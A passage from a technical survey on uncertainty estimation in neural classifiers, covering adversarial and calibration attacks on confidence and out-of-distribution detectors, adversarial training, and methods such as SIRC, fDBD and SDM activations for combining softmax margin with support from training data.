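On CIFAR-10, density failed even against attackers who didn't know about it. In 80% of cases, the altered image had a higher density under its new, wrong class than the original had under its own class. Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the opposite when they used a Carlini–Wagner attack, as density fell in 92% of the altered images. Their version of the attack changes few pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner kept the straight-line distance from the original image small and aimed for a particular wrong class. The networks also differed, and these differences may explain the conflicting results.

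Dropout variance worked better on photographs, catching 95% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and 75% of the altered digits when the attacker was unaware of it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) reports that Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack evaded dropout variance 98% of the time but needed notably large changes. Even so, none of the ten detectors forced the attacker to make visible changes to the CIFAR-10 images.

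A detector can also succeed because of a quirk in the data. One of the ten looked for unusual variation along directions where natural images hardly vary. It worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a digit image are nearly always 0 and ordinary attacks change them slightly. These pixels correspond to the coordinate y in the tilted-boundary example. An attacker who knows this can leave them unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the method found no difference between natural and altered images.

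### Why support is no safer than the margin

An attacker with a copy of the network can search for a small change to the pixels that increases support, in the same way as for one that raises confidence. The attacker can't move the training examples, but the detector measures the distance from those examples to the input's features, and the attacker controls the input. The network computes features and logits in the same forward pass, so the attacker can work out how a change to the pixels affects either.

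An attacker can choose among many images that have nearly the same features. ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image to 512 features. Where the network is roughly linear, holding all 512 at chosen values imposes 512 conditions on the pixels, which leaves at least 2,560 independent directions in which they can still change. This doesn't guarantee that a small change can give an image the features of a chosen class B. But if one does, the image passes both checks. The logits depend only on the last layer's features, so an image with the features of a typical B has a typical B's margin as well as its support.

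Deep k-Nearest Neighbors compares neighbours at every layer, so an attacker has more conditions to meet, some of them in early layers that stay closer to the pixels. Its neighbour counts also change in jumps, which makes it harder to search for a successful attack. But the counts depend entirely on distances that change smoothly with the input, so the jumps hinder an attacker without guaranteeing that an attack will fail.

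DUQ makes the attack easier because it uses one score for both the class and the certainty. Ledda and colleagues point out that moving an image towards the centre of a wrong class changes the label and lowers the uncertainty at the same time.

### Attacks that leave every label unchanged

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made ImageNet classifiers less confident in their correct predictions and more confident in their wrong ones. Accuracy stayed the same, so someone monitoring only accuracy would not notice the attack. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) for attackers with full knowledge of the network. The column headings are the maximum change to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

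| Classifier | No attack | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.292 | 0.553 |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.145 | 0.570 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| MobileNetV2 with dropout, 30 passes | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.343 | 0.623 |

The ordinary EfficientNet-B0 got 22.3% of the images wrong, so ranking its predictions at random would give an area of about 0.223. An attack with a limit of 0.0005 made ranking by confidence worse than random. That limit is about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Saving the image in such a file would round the change away, so the attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers to the network. At a limit of 0.005, which is more than one step, the area reached 0.553. The worst possible area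 is 0.558, when every error ranks above every correct prediction. Almost all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

Attackers without access to the network did less damage. They raised the area for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.185 with a limit of 0.005 and to 0.301 with a limit of 0.05. They also had to know which predictions were wrong, or have another model that could guess this well enough, which makes the attack hard to carry out on a large scale.

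Training a network to decline doubtful inputs didn't help much either. SelectiveNet learns a separate output that determines which inputs it answers. On CIFAR-10, an attack limited to changes of 0.005 raised one such network's error rate on the inputs it answered from 0.12% to about 8%.

### False doubt and false confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack combines two effects. False doubt makes correct predictions look unreliable, which can overwhelm the people who review flagged cases, while false confidence hides wrong predictions from them. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) measured the two effects separately, again without changing any labels. Their attackers could only query the network, and the effects were severe even when the change was limited to 0.05 or less. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among predictions with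 similar confidence.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Average confidence: before / false doubt / false confidence | Calibration error: before / false doubt / false confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.916 / 0.465 / 0.996 | 0.052 / 0.540 / 0.124 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.882 / 0.404 / 0.974 | 0.064 / 0.572 / 0.043 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.980 / 0.591 / 0.998 | 0.019 / 0.396 / 0.029 |
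| Vision transformer, traffic signs | 94.7% | 0.922 / 0.498 / 0.976 | 0.040 / 0.459 / 0.029 |

Calibration error understates the harm of false confidence in accurate networks. A network that is 97.2% accurate and always 100% confident has a calibration error of only 0.028, yet no confidence threshold could catch any of its mistakes. By this measure, false doubt looks far more harmful than false confidence, which even improved the calibration of the vision transformers because they had been underconfident.

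Attackers also needed fewer queries to create false doubt than false confidence. For CIFAR-100 images to which ResNet-50 gave about 90% confidence, they needed 8.5 queries on average to lower the confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. Part of the difference comes from the confidence scale. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the step from 90% to 99% is about three times as large as the step from 90% to 80%. From 80%, a rise of ten points is 1.5 times as large as a fall of ten, and attackers needed 9.8 queries for the rise and 6.5 for the fall, also a ratio of 1.5. But the scale can't explain the results for the vision transformer at 90%, where attackers needed 20 queries to create doubt and 884 to create confidence.

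### Unfamiliar inputs, ensembles and distance scores

False confidence is especially dangerous when the input is unfamiliar, because no label the network can give would be right and a high uncertainty score may be the only warning. In 2023, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 familiar images from CIFAR-10 with 900 unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100 and let an attacker change the unfamiliar images by up to 8/255 per pixel. Without an attack, dropout and ensembles tended to reject the unfamiliar images first. As the changes grew, this tendency weakened and eventually reversed, so that the methods rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

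DUQ's distance score also deteriorated quickly under small changes, but it didn't fail completely under larger ones. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images start so far from every class centre that an attacker struggles to bring them very close. But their attack on DUQ ran for only 10 steps, compared with 150 for the attacks on dropout and ensembles, so a longer attack might do better.

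Ledda and colleagues call ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single network, and larger ensembles more resilient still. Ledda and colleagues measured how far the variance fell, which was to about 10⁻⁶ for ensembles and 10⁻⁴ for dropout. Both values are close to zero, and neither shows whether wrong predictions still rank below right ones, which Galil and El-Yaniv measured. In their results, an ensemble of five had a clear advantage at a limit of 0.0005 but almost none at 0.005.

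An ensemble also does not protect a user from an attacker who has access to only one of its members. Obadinma and colleagues built false-doubt attacks against a vision transformer and tested them on an ensemble that averaged its outputs with those of a ResNet-50. The ensemble's average confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.71 with one attack and to 0.64 with another.

### Adversarial training

To create the most doubt, an attacker has to bring an input to a decision boundary. Adversarial training makes boundaries harder to reach, so it should limit false doubt as well as changed labels. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that it also limits false confidence, because it makes networks underconfident. They consider two classes and unlimited data. Let z be the true probability of class A at an input and β the most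 by which an attacker can move the network's output. The output that minimises the adversarial training loss is then

α = z − β(2z − 1).

If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the network gives A a probability of 0.74, so the attacker starts from a lower confidence. But an attacker who can add 0.2 still reaches 0.94, which is above the true probability of 0.9. In general, α + β equals z + 2β(1 − z), which is never below z. In this model, the network's lower starting confidence reduces false confidence but does not rule it out.

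Ledda and colleagues then tested 23 adversarially trained networks, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For each network, they measured the average gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce for an image. Apart from one result they consider unreliable, the gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where entropy can't exceed 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91. This comparison includes no ordinarily trained networks, so it doesn't measure how much adversarial training helped.

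False-confidence attacks left most of the CIFAR-10 networks underconfident or close to calibrated, and none became overconfident by more than 6 points. But on ImageNet, four of the eight networks became overconfident by 12 to 28 points. The protection was also weaker for unfamiliar inputs. For six networks trained on CIFAR-10, entropy detected new but similar classes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. After attacks on the unfamiliar images, five fell to between 0.64 and 0.68. The sixth, which had the highest AUROC before the attack, fell to 0.35, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

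Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection, but their figures are more mixed. At a limit of 0.0005, the attack raised the area for the adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 by about a third as much as for the ordinary one. At 0.005, it raised the area by slightly more than for the ordinary one. They tested one adversarially trained network, from a method whose inventors used adversarial examples to improve recognition. Ledda and colleagues took their networks from a public leaderboard for resistance to attack. Both findings can be right if protection depends on how strongly the training favours robustness over accuracy.

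Obadinma and colleagues' comparison of defences on CIFAR-100 images shows that trade-off. The attack made the classifier less confident in its correct predictions and more confident in its wrong ones.

| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before attack | Calibration error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 88% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 79% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
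| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 84% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 88% | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Three networks from a robustness leaderboard | 62–69% | 0.137–0.190 | 0.209–0.248 |

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, improved calibration on ordinary images but did not help against the attack. The leaderboard networks were stable, but they were poorly calibrated from the start and got about a third of the images wrong.

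### Raising, lowering and guaranteeing confidence

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues proposed, did about as well after the attack as the leaderboard networks, without losing accuracy as they did. It moves low confidence values into a narrow high range, on the assumption that an accurate network's predictions are mostly right. This closes the average gap between confidence and accuracy. But if a rescaling keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, it can't move wrong ones back below right ones, so it wouldn't help someone choose which cases to review.

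Stutz and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2020. Their version of adversarial training, as Obadinma and colleagues describe it, teaches the network to give attacked images low confidence so that a threshold can filter them out. This is a sensible defense against an attacker who wants the system to accept a wrong label, but it doesn't obviously help against one who wants to create false doubt, since low confidence is that attacker's goal.

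These results all depend on which attacks the researchers tried. A variant of randomized smoothing also covers untried attacks by guaranteeing a lower limit on a smoothed classifier's expected confidence. Obadinma and colleagues found that this limit was about the same for attacked images as for the originals, although the attacks affected the smoothed classifier's accuracy. They consider such methods too slow and inaccurate to replace other defences. A lower limit also helps only against false doubt, so preventing false confidence on unfamiliar inputs would require an upper limit on the confidence that any small change could produce.

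### Whether two signals cost the attacker more

If a system checks both margin and support, an attacker must change the input at least as much as the harder check alone requires. Whether passing both checks takes a larger change than passing the margin check alone depends on where the user measures support. In the tilted-boundary example, A and B are centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the classifier predicts B if x + 10y is above 2. Suppose a user accepts a prediction of B only if its margin is at least 2, as for a typical B, and adds a rule that the input must lie within 2.5 of the centre of B. The table shows the smallest change that turns the centre of A into an accepted B.

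| Check | Smallest change |
|---|---|
| Label only | 0.20 |
| Margin | 0.40 |
| Margin, and support measured on x + 10y | 0.40 |
| Margin, and support measured on x and y | 1.53 |

Measuring support on the raw input nearly quadruples the change an attacker must make to the input, while measuring it on the feature that the classifier already uses adds nothing. A stricter rule, requiring the raw input to lie within 1.5 of the centre of B, could stop the attack altogether, because the input's x would have to exceed 2.5 and a person would then call it a B too. That rule would also reject more genuine Bs. For photographs, researchers mostly measure support in feature space, where it may add the least to the change an attacker must make.

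Experiments suggest that attacks on a network's confidence often disturb the support from training examples as well. Obadinma and colleagues tested Lee and colleagues' class-centre detector on CIFAR-100 images altered by an attacker who could only query the network. The detector's AUROC was 0.90 for false doubt and 0.78 for false confidence, compared with nearly 1 for attacks that changed the label. On photographs of objects in 101 categories, however, its AUROC was only 0.60 for false doubt created by an attacker with full access to the network.

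None of these attackers tried to keep the support normal, so the figures show only how well support exposes attackers who ignore it. They don't measure how much distortion an attacker would need to keep it normal. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on CIFAR-10 usually raised the density even when they weren't designed to. Carlini and Wagner also attacked density and dropout variance separately, although Feinman and colleagues had combined the two in one detector, so we can't tell from their results how much distortion it would take to evade both at once.

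A convincing test would use one network, one set of images and attackers with full knowledge of the system. It would compare the margin check alone, the support check alone and both together, with each version set to reject the same share of ordinary inputs. The shares must match because two checks that each reject 5% can together reject up to 10%, and a single check strict enough to reject 10% would also be harder to evade. The test should report the smallest change to an image at which, say, half of the attacks succeed. If that change is clearly larger for the pair than for the better single check, the second signal has made attacks harder, and if it is also large enough for a person to notice, the second signal has made them less useful.

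A test of a check that combines both signals would need strong attacks. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested caught 99% of simple attacks but only 81% of stronger ones, where it also had a 28% false alarm rate. They also warn that the most obvious way to set up an adaptive attack often makes a detector look safer than it is. Ledda and colleagues consider one result in their ranking unreliable, that of the network with the smallest entropy gap, because its design hampers the type of attack they used. A joint check could likewise look strong because evasive inputs are harder to find, even though they are just as close as before. Testers can reduce this risk by also trying other kinds of attack, including ones built against a different network.

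## How to weigh the two signals in one score

An automatic system that measures both margin and support must still either answer or decline, and for that choice it doesn't matter which of the two is low. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that a system should reject both misclassified familiar inputs and unfamiliar inputs, so a score that mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may do no harm here. The difficulty is deciding how much missing support should count compared with a small margin, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

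### Weights that follow from the costs

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best possible rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that a wrong answer on a familiar input costs 1, declining a familiar input costs c, and answering an unfamiliar input costs u, whatever the label. Declining an unfamiliar input costs nothing. Let s be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and let p_in and p_out be the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. At a point x, the expected cost of answering is proportional to

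(1 − s) p_in(x) (1 − max p_k(x)) + s p_out(x) u,

and the expected cost of declining is proportional to (1 − s) p_in(x) c. Dividing both by (1 − s) p_in(x) gives the rule: decline if

(1 − max p_k(x)) + λ p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c, where λ = u s / (1 − s).

The left side adds the chance of error on a familiar input to a penalty for looking unfamiliar. With λ = 0, the rule becomes Chow's rule for ambiguity. If errors on familiar inputs have zero weight, only the density ratio matters, much as in rejection by distance.

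In the three-cluster example, suppose unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over a square that runs from −30 to 30 along both axes. The table compares two penalty settings. In one, answering an unfamiliar input carries no penalty. In the other, half of all inputs are unfamiliar and the penalty for answering one is ten times that for an ordinary error, so λ is 10. The table also includes the point (−1.9, −1.9), which has little support but lies far from any boundary.

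| Point | Chance of error | Density ratio p_out / p_in | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| P2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| P3 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| (−1.9, −1.9) | practically 0 | 0.19 | practically 0 | 1.94 |
| P4 | practically 0 | about 10^171 | practically 0 | about 10^172 |

Raising λ from 0 to 10 moves P4 from the safest of the five points to the least safe. P3 is the least safe at λ = 0, and P1 is the safest at λ = 10. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the system answers at P1, P4 and (−1.9, −1.9) when λ = 0, but only at P1 when λ = 10.

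The exact weight hardly matters for P4, which ranks last unless λ is extremely small, but it does matter for points with moderate support. For example, the point (−1.9, −1.9) has a total of 0.02 when λ is 0.1, so the system answers there. Once λ exceeds about 5, the same point ranks below even P3.

The result also depends on where unfamiliar inputs come from, which users rarely know. If the square were ten times as wide, every density ratio would be a hundred times smaller, and the system would answer at (−1.9, −1.9) even with λ = 10. If the unfamiliar inputs instead clustered around the centre of A, the system might have to decline at P1, even though P1 has plenty of support. Computing the ratio therefore requires the density of unfamiliar inputs as well as the density under the training data.

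Softmax confidence can't replace a measure of support from training examples. Suppose that at some input the true chances are 1.9% for class A, 0.1% for class B and 98% for a class that was missing from training. A network that has learned the proportions of the known classes gives A a confidence of 95%. At another input, where A has a 60% chance and B has 40%, it gives A a confidence of 60%. A threshold between 60% and 95% would keep the first answer, which has a 98.1% chance of being wrong, and discard the second, which has a 40% chance of being wrong. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for some class probabilities, no fixed confidence threshold reproduces the best decisions.

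### SIRC and the cost-weighted sum

Narasimhan and colleagues turn their rule into a practical score by replacing the unknown quantities with estimates. Softmax confidence replaces max p_k(x), and a feature score S, which is higher for familiar inputs, replaces p_in / p_out. The combined score is (1 − confidence) + λ/S. If both estimates are accurate, the decisions are close to the best possible.

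Xia and Bouganis had earlier proposed a product, which they call Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). Written as a measure of doubt, it is

(1 − confidence) × (1 + exp(−(S − μ)/σ − 3)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of S on familiar data. For a typical familiar input, the second factor is 1.05, so confidence alone decides. The factor is 2 when S is three standard deviations below its mean, 8.4 at five and about 150 at eight. A prediction with 99% confidence and a feature score five standard deviations below the mean therefore ranks with a typical familiar prediction at 92%.

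Neither of the two feature scores tested uses the predicted class. The norm is the sum of the absolute values of the features. The residual measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary, negated so that familiar inputs score higher. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with an error rate of 19%. The table gives one AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors and another, averaged over nine datasets, for separating correct predictions from unfamiliar images.

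| Score | Errors on familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Norm | 0.481 | 0.782 |
| Residual | 0.476 | 0.585 |
| SIRC with confidence and norm | at least 0.902 | 0.915 |
| SIRC with confidence and residual | at least 0.902 | 0.926 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |

The energy score, log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …), detected unfamiliar images better than confidence did but was much worse at finding errors. SIRC improved the detection of unfamiliar images with almost no loss in error detection. The average gains were small, however, and SIRC was no better than confidence on classes similar to the training classes.

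The product also limits the harm from a bad feature score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual had an AUROC of 0.38, worse than guessing. At a threshold that kept 95% of correct predictions, ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 45% of these frames, while energy alone accepted 14%. SIRC with the residual and softmax entropy accepted 18%, about the same as entropy alone.

Narasimhan and colleagues compared SIRC with their own cost-weighted sum, using the same feature scores for both. Half of the test images were unfamiliar, and accepting an unfamiliar image counted three times as much as accepting a misclassified familiar one. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better), averaged over five unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR-100 and eight for ImageNet.

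| Familiar images | Feature score | Softmax confidence alone | SIRC | Cost-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Norm | 0.344 | 0.327 | 0.254 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual | 0.344 | 0.327 | 0.301 |
| ImageNet | Norm | 0.233 | 0.232 | 0.273 |
| ImageNet | Residual | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.208 |

The sum was clearly better on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the sum with the norm did worse than softmax confidence on all eight datasets. The sum with the residual ranged from 0.096 better than confidence, on photographs of faces, to 0.053 worse, on ImageNet-O. SIRC was never more than 0.007 worse than confidence on any dataset. In theory, the best rule is a sum, but only when its second term estimates the density ratio well. Giving a large weight to a poor estimate can make the score worse than leaving support out.

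Because SIRC multiplies its two factors, it can rate a prediction as reliable when the softmax confidence is extremely close to 1, even if the input is far from familiar data. Suppose S is minus the distance to the centre of the predicted class. In the three-cluster example, this distance averages 1.25 on familiar data, with a standard deviation of 0.66, and P4 is 41 standard deviations above that average. The second factor is then about 4 × 10^16. But 1 − confidence at P4 is about 10^−38, so the product is still practically zero, and SIRC rates P4 as more reliable than P1.

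If S is the logarithm of class A's density instead, P4 is 399 standard deviations below the mean and the product is enormous, so SIRC ranks P4 last. Both versions of S rank inputs by the same distance, but on different scales. Anyone who uses a product should therefore check its scale on extreme inputs. The program must also calculate 1 − confidence directly from the logits, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the confidence at P4 to exactly 1, which makes the product 0.

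### Boundary distance relative to the training mean

*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) combines boundary distance with position relative to the training data, without fitting a density. For each class other than the predicted one, the method divides the logit gap by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. This gives the feature-space distance to the boundary where the two classes tie. It is a lower bound on the distance to the other class's region, since a point past that boundary might still belong to a third class, but it is exact for the nearest boundary. The score, fDBD, is the average of these distances divided by the distance from the input's features to the mean of all the training features. A low score suggests an unfamiliar input.

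The division is there because Liu and Qin found that distances to the boundaries tend to grow as features move away from the training mean, for both familiar and unfamiliar images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that dividing compares inputs at equal deviations from the mean.

In the three-cluster example, the training mean is at about (1.33, 1.33). P1 is 1.8 and 1.9 from the two boundaries and 1.68 from the mean, so its score, the average boundary distance divided by the distance from the mean, is 1.85 / 1.68 = 1.10. The other points score 0.72 for P2, 0.12 for P3 and 0.73 for P4. P4's average boundary distance is 22, and dividing by its distance from the mean lowers its score only to about that of P2, an ordinary ambiguous point. The Trust Score had the same problem. The score at (1.3, 1.3), in the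 sparse region between the clusters, is more surprising. The average boundary distance there is only 0.7, but the point is 0.05 from the mean, so its score is about 15, far higher than that of P1.

That second failure may be less common in trained networks. If the class centres are evenly spread and all the logits tie at the training mean, the boundary distances also shrink to zero there. The ratio then depends only on the direction of the features from the mean. The score would therefore measure how clearly an input points towards one class, which can reveal unfamiliar inputs but doesn't measure support.

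The score did well in experiments. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images.

| Score | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of familiar ones are | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.901 | 61% | 0.53 ms |
| Class-centre distance | 0.870 | 36% | 2.83 ms |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 34% | 1.95 ms |
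| fDBD | 0.942 | 31% | 0.53 ms |

The fDBD score detected unfamiliar images about as well as a search for neighbours did, and took no measurable extra time. It was slightly worse than softmax energy on photographs of places. The tests did not measure how well fDBD ranks likely errors, which a user would need to know to decline those as well. Energy ranked them poorly in Xia and Bouganis's experiments.

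### Correcting confidence in sparse regions

A user can adjust the confidence itself instead of adding a penalty. Xiong and colleagues' proximity-informed calibration (2023) does this to correct overconfidence in sparse regions. The general idea is to compare predictions that have the same confidence but different support. Suppose that, among held-out predictions with about 90% confidence, those with many close training examples are right 92% of the time and those with few are right 78%. The corrected confidence is 92% or 78%, depending on the input's support.

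The corrected value is a probability of being right, so the user can apply Chow's rule to it directly, without choosing a separate weight for support. But the correction needs enough labelled predictions at each combination of confidence and support, and it covers only the sparse regions that contain held-out data. No familiar example lies near P4, so a correction fitted on familiar data would have to extrapolate to it.

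### Similarity-Distance-Magnitude activations

Schmaltz's method builds support into the function that turns logits into probabilities. It keeps a language model's weights fixed and trains a small network, called an adaptor, on the model's hidden states. The adaptor outputs a shorter list of features and new logits. The method then uses three quantities:

- **Similarity, q.** The number of nearest training examples in a row that have the predicted label and that the adaptor classified correctly. If the nearest example fails either test, q is 0.
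- **Distance, d.** A number from 0 to 1 that compares the distance to the nearest training example with the same distance for held-out examples. If it is greater than for 90% of the held-out examples of one class and 70% of those of the other, d is the smaller remainder, 0.1.
- **Magnitude.** The adaptor's logits, as in an ordinary softmax.

The Similarity-Distance-Magnitude (SDM) activation gives class i the probability

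(2 + q)^(d z_i) / ((2 + q)^(d z_1) + (2 + q)^(d z_2) + … ).

This is the same as multiplying the logits by d × ln(2 + q) before applying the softmax. If the logits are 3 and 0, an ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.95. With q = 50 and d = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.9 × ln 52 = 3.56, which raises the margin between the logits to 10.7 and the probability to more than 0.9999. With q = 0 and d = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.07, which reduces the margin to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55.

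When d is 0, every class gets the same probability, whatever the margin and the neighbours' labels. This would happen to P4, even though nearly all of its closest neighbours belong to A. But when q is 0, the probability can still be high. For example, with d = 1, logits of 3 and 0 give 0.89. A very large margin can also outweigh a small d. With q = 0 and d = 0.1, a margin of 88 gives a probability above 0.99.

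Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, warns that the activation alone isn't enough for calibrated probabilities, partly because chance affects how the data are split and how the adaptor learns. The method used in the tests therefore adds a stricter rule. It calculates

q′ = min(q, (2 + q)^p),

where p is the SDM probability of the predicted class, and answers only if q′ reaches a minimum and p reaches a threshold for that class. To choose the minimum, a program tries progressively larger values on held-out data. For each value, it finds the probability that 95% of the remaining examples of each class reach for their true class. It stops when this probability is at least 0.95 for every class. If it never is, the method declines every input.

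For film reviews and Phi-3.5, a small open language model, the minimum q′ was 52.2. The example with q = 50 has an SDM probability above 0.9999, but its q′ of 50 is below that minimum, so the method would decline to answer. An answer requires at least 53 matching neighbours in a row.

### The price of declining

Schmaltz tested the method on Phi-3.5 and Mixtral, a larger open model. The adaptors learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then classified new reviews and 4,750 social-media posts, which are shorter and cover other subjects. The table compares the full SDM rule with a softmax threshold of 0.95 on an ordinary adaptor of the same design.

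| Texts | Model | Softmax: share answered | Softmax: accuracy | SDM: share answered | SDM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Phi-3.5 | 84% | 99% | 68% | 99% |
| Film reviews | Mixtral | 87% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Social-media posts | Phi-3.5 | 9% | 85% | 1% | 100% |
| Social-media posts | Mixtral | 10% | 87% | 1–3% | 95% |

On familiar reviews, the SDM rule answered fewer inputs without a noticeable gain in accuracy. On the posts, it avoided the softmax's unreliable answers by declining nearly all of them. With Phi-3.5, it made no errors on the roughly 50 posts it answered, but a true error rate of up to about 6% would still be plausible with a sample that small.

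Most of the declined answers would have been right. If the Phi-3.5 adaptor trained with SDM answered every post, 88% of its labels would be correct. Out of 100 posts, the SDM rule gives about one correct answer and declines about 87 correct labels to avoid 12 wrong ones. By Chow's rule, declining all 99 is better than answering them only if each refusal does less than about an eighth of the harm of a wrong answer. Declining this often could therefore make sense in medicine but not for sorting customer comments.

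Less strict rules sometimes kept more answers. With Mixtral, a plain threshold of 0.95 on the SDM probability kept answers for 8% of the posts, with 97% accuracy. A Bayesian last layer, which treats the final weights as uncertain, kept answers for about 12%, with 96% accuracy. Despite this overall accuracy, only 79% of its negative labels were right, below Schmaltz's target of 95% for each label. On film reviews with their words shuffled, the full SDM rule kept answers for less than 1%, while the ordinary softmax with Phi-3.5 kept them for about a quarter with 97% accuracy, so a model can sometimes classify unfamiliar text correctly.

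The method was more limited on a harder task, in which the models judged whether 245 short statements were true. With Phi-3.5, the SDM rule answered 12% of them, all correctly, but never answered "false". With Mixtral, the search found no minimum that met the 95% target, so the method answered none. At a target of 94%, it answered 19% with 96% accuracy, so a small change in the target can determine whether the system gives any answers.

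Schmaltz also tested which parts of the activation mattered. At a threshold of 0.95, the Phi-3.5 adaptor answered 54% of the film reviews when the activation used distance but not similarity (the count of agreeing neighbours), and 81% when it used both. Accuracy was 99% either way. Including similarity made the method abstain less often on familiar data.

These results come from the method's developer, Schmaltz, who works at Reexpress AI, a company that develops SDM methods and publishes code for them. Tests by other groups, in which every method answered the same share of inputs, would be stronger evidence. No method could then gain accuracy just by answering fewer questions.

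### Why weights fitted on familiar data undervalue support

One way to set the weights is to fit a logistic regression that uses margin and support to predict whether the classifier's label is correct. The regression will usually give support too little weight if every example in the fit is familiar.

The three-cluster example shows why. Its classifier outputs the true probabilities, so once the logits are known, support adds no information about whether the label for a familiar input is right. A regression that can represent those probabilities, fitted to enough familiar data, gives support a weight of zero. The score would then rank P4 as the safest of the four points. Adding familiar data wouldn't help, because these data don't include the inputs for which support matters. In the rule of Narasimhan and colleagues, support enters through p_out, and familiar data contain no information about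 p_out.

The same thing can happen in trained networks. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, the norm had an AUROC of 0.48 for errors on familiar images, about the same as guessing, but 0.78 for unfamiliar ones. A user who judged the norm only by errors on familiar images would discard it. Familiar data can still show that support is useful where a network is overconfident about rare examples, as proximity-informed calibration assumes, but they can't show how much weight support should get on unfamiliar data.

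One way to avoid this problem is to set the effect of support in advance. SIRC uses the mean and spread of the feature score on familiar data to set the point at which support begins to count, without fitting to errors. SDM uses a formula that makes the probabilities equal when an input is too far from the training data. Another way is to include doubtful inputs when fitting the weights, as Feinman and colleagues did with attacked images. The weights then suit those inputs but may not suit others.

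### Choosing a sum, a product, a minimum or a learned rule

Adding the two signals suits a user who can put a number on how bad each mistake is and has a feature score that tracks the density ratio reasonably well. Either term can then be large enough to make the system decline to predict. The ImageNet results suggest checking the feature score on several kinds of unfamiliar input before giving it much weight.

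SIRC's product is safer when the feature score is unreliable, because confident predictions on familiar inputs stay near the top of the ranking even if the feature score is useless. It is a poor choice when the main danger is an input like P4, unless the support factor can grow faster than the softmax uncertainty shrinks. SDM multiplies the margin itself, so a distance measure of zero removes all confidence. This suits tasks where an answer without nearby training examples is never acceptable.

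Taking the minimum of the two scores suits cases in which either weakness alone should rule out an answer and nobody can say how bad each kind of mistake would be. The user puts both scores on a common scale, such as the percentage of familiar inputs that score lower, and the system declines to answer if the smaller value falls below a limit. Under this rule, a strong margin can't make up for weak support. With a limit of 5%, the system would decline at (−1.9, −1.9), whereas it would answer if it used a sum with a small λ.

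A learned rule needs a sample of the inputs that the system will actually receive. Narasimhan and colleagues show that these inputs don't need labels. They train an extra output to tell the familiar training images from an unlabelled mixture collected in use. If 90% of the mixture is familiar, the ratio of its density to the familiar density is

0.9 + 0.1 p_out(x) / p_in(x).

An estimate of 2.9 at some input therefore means that p_out / p_in is 20. The user doesn't need to know the 90% share in advance. The ratio being estimated equals that share at any input that no unfamiliar source could produce, so the user can estimate the share from a small set of such inputs.

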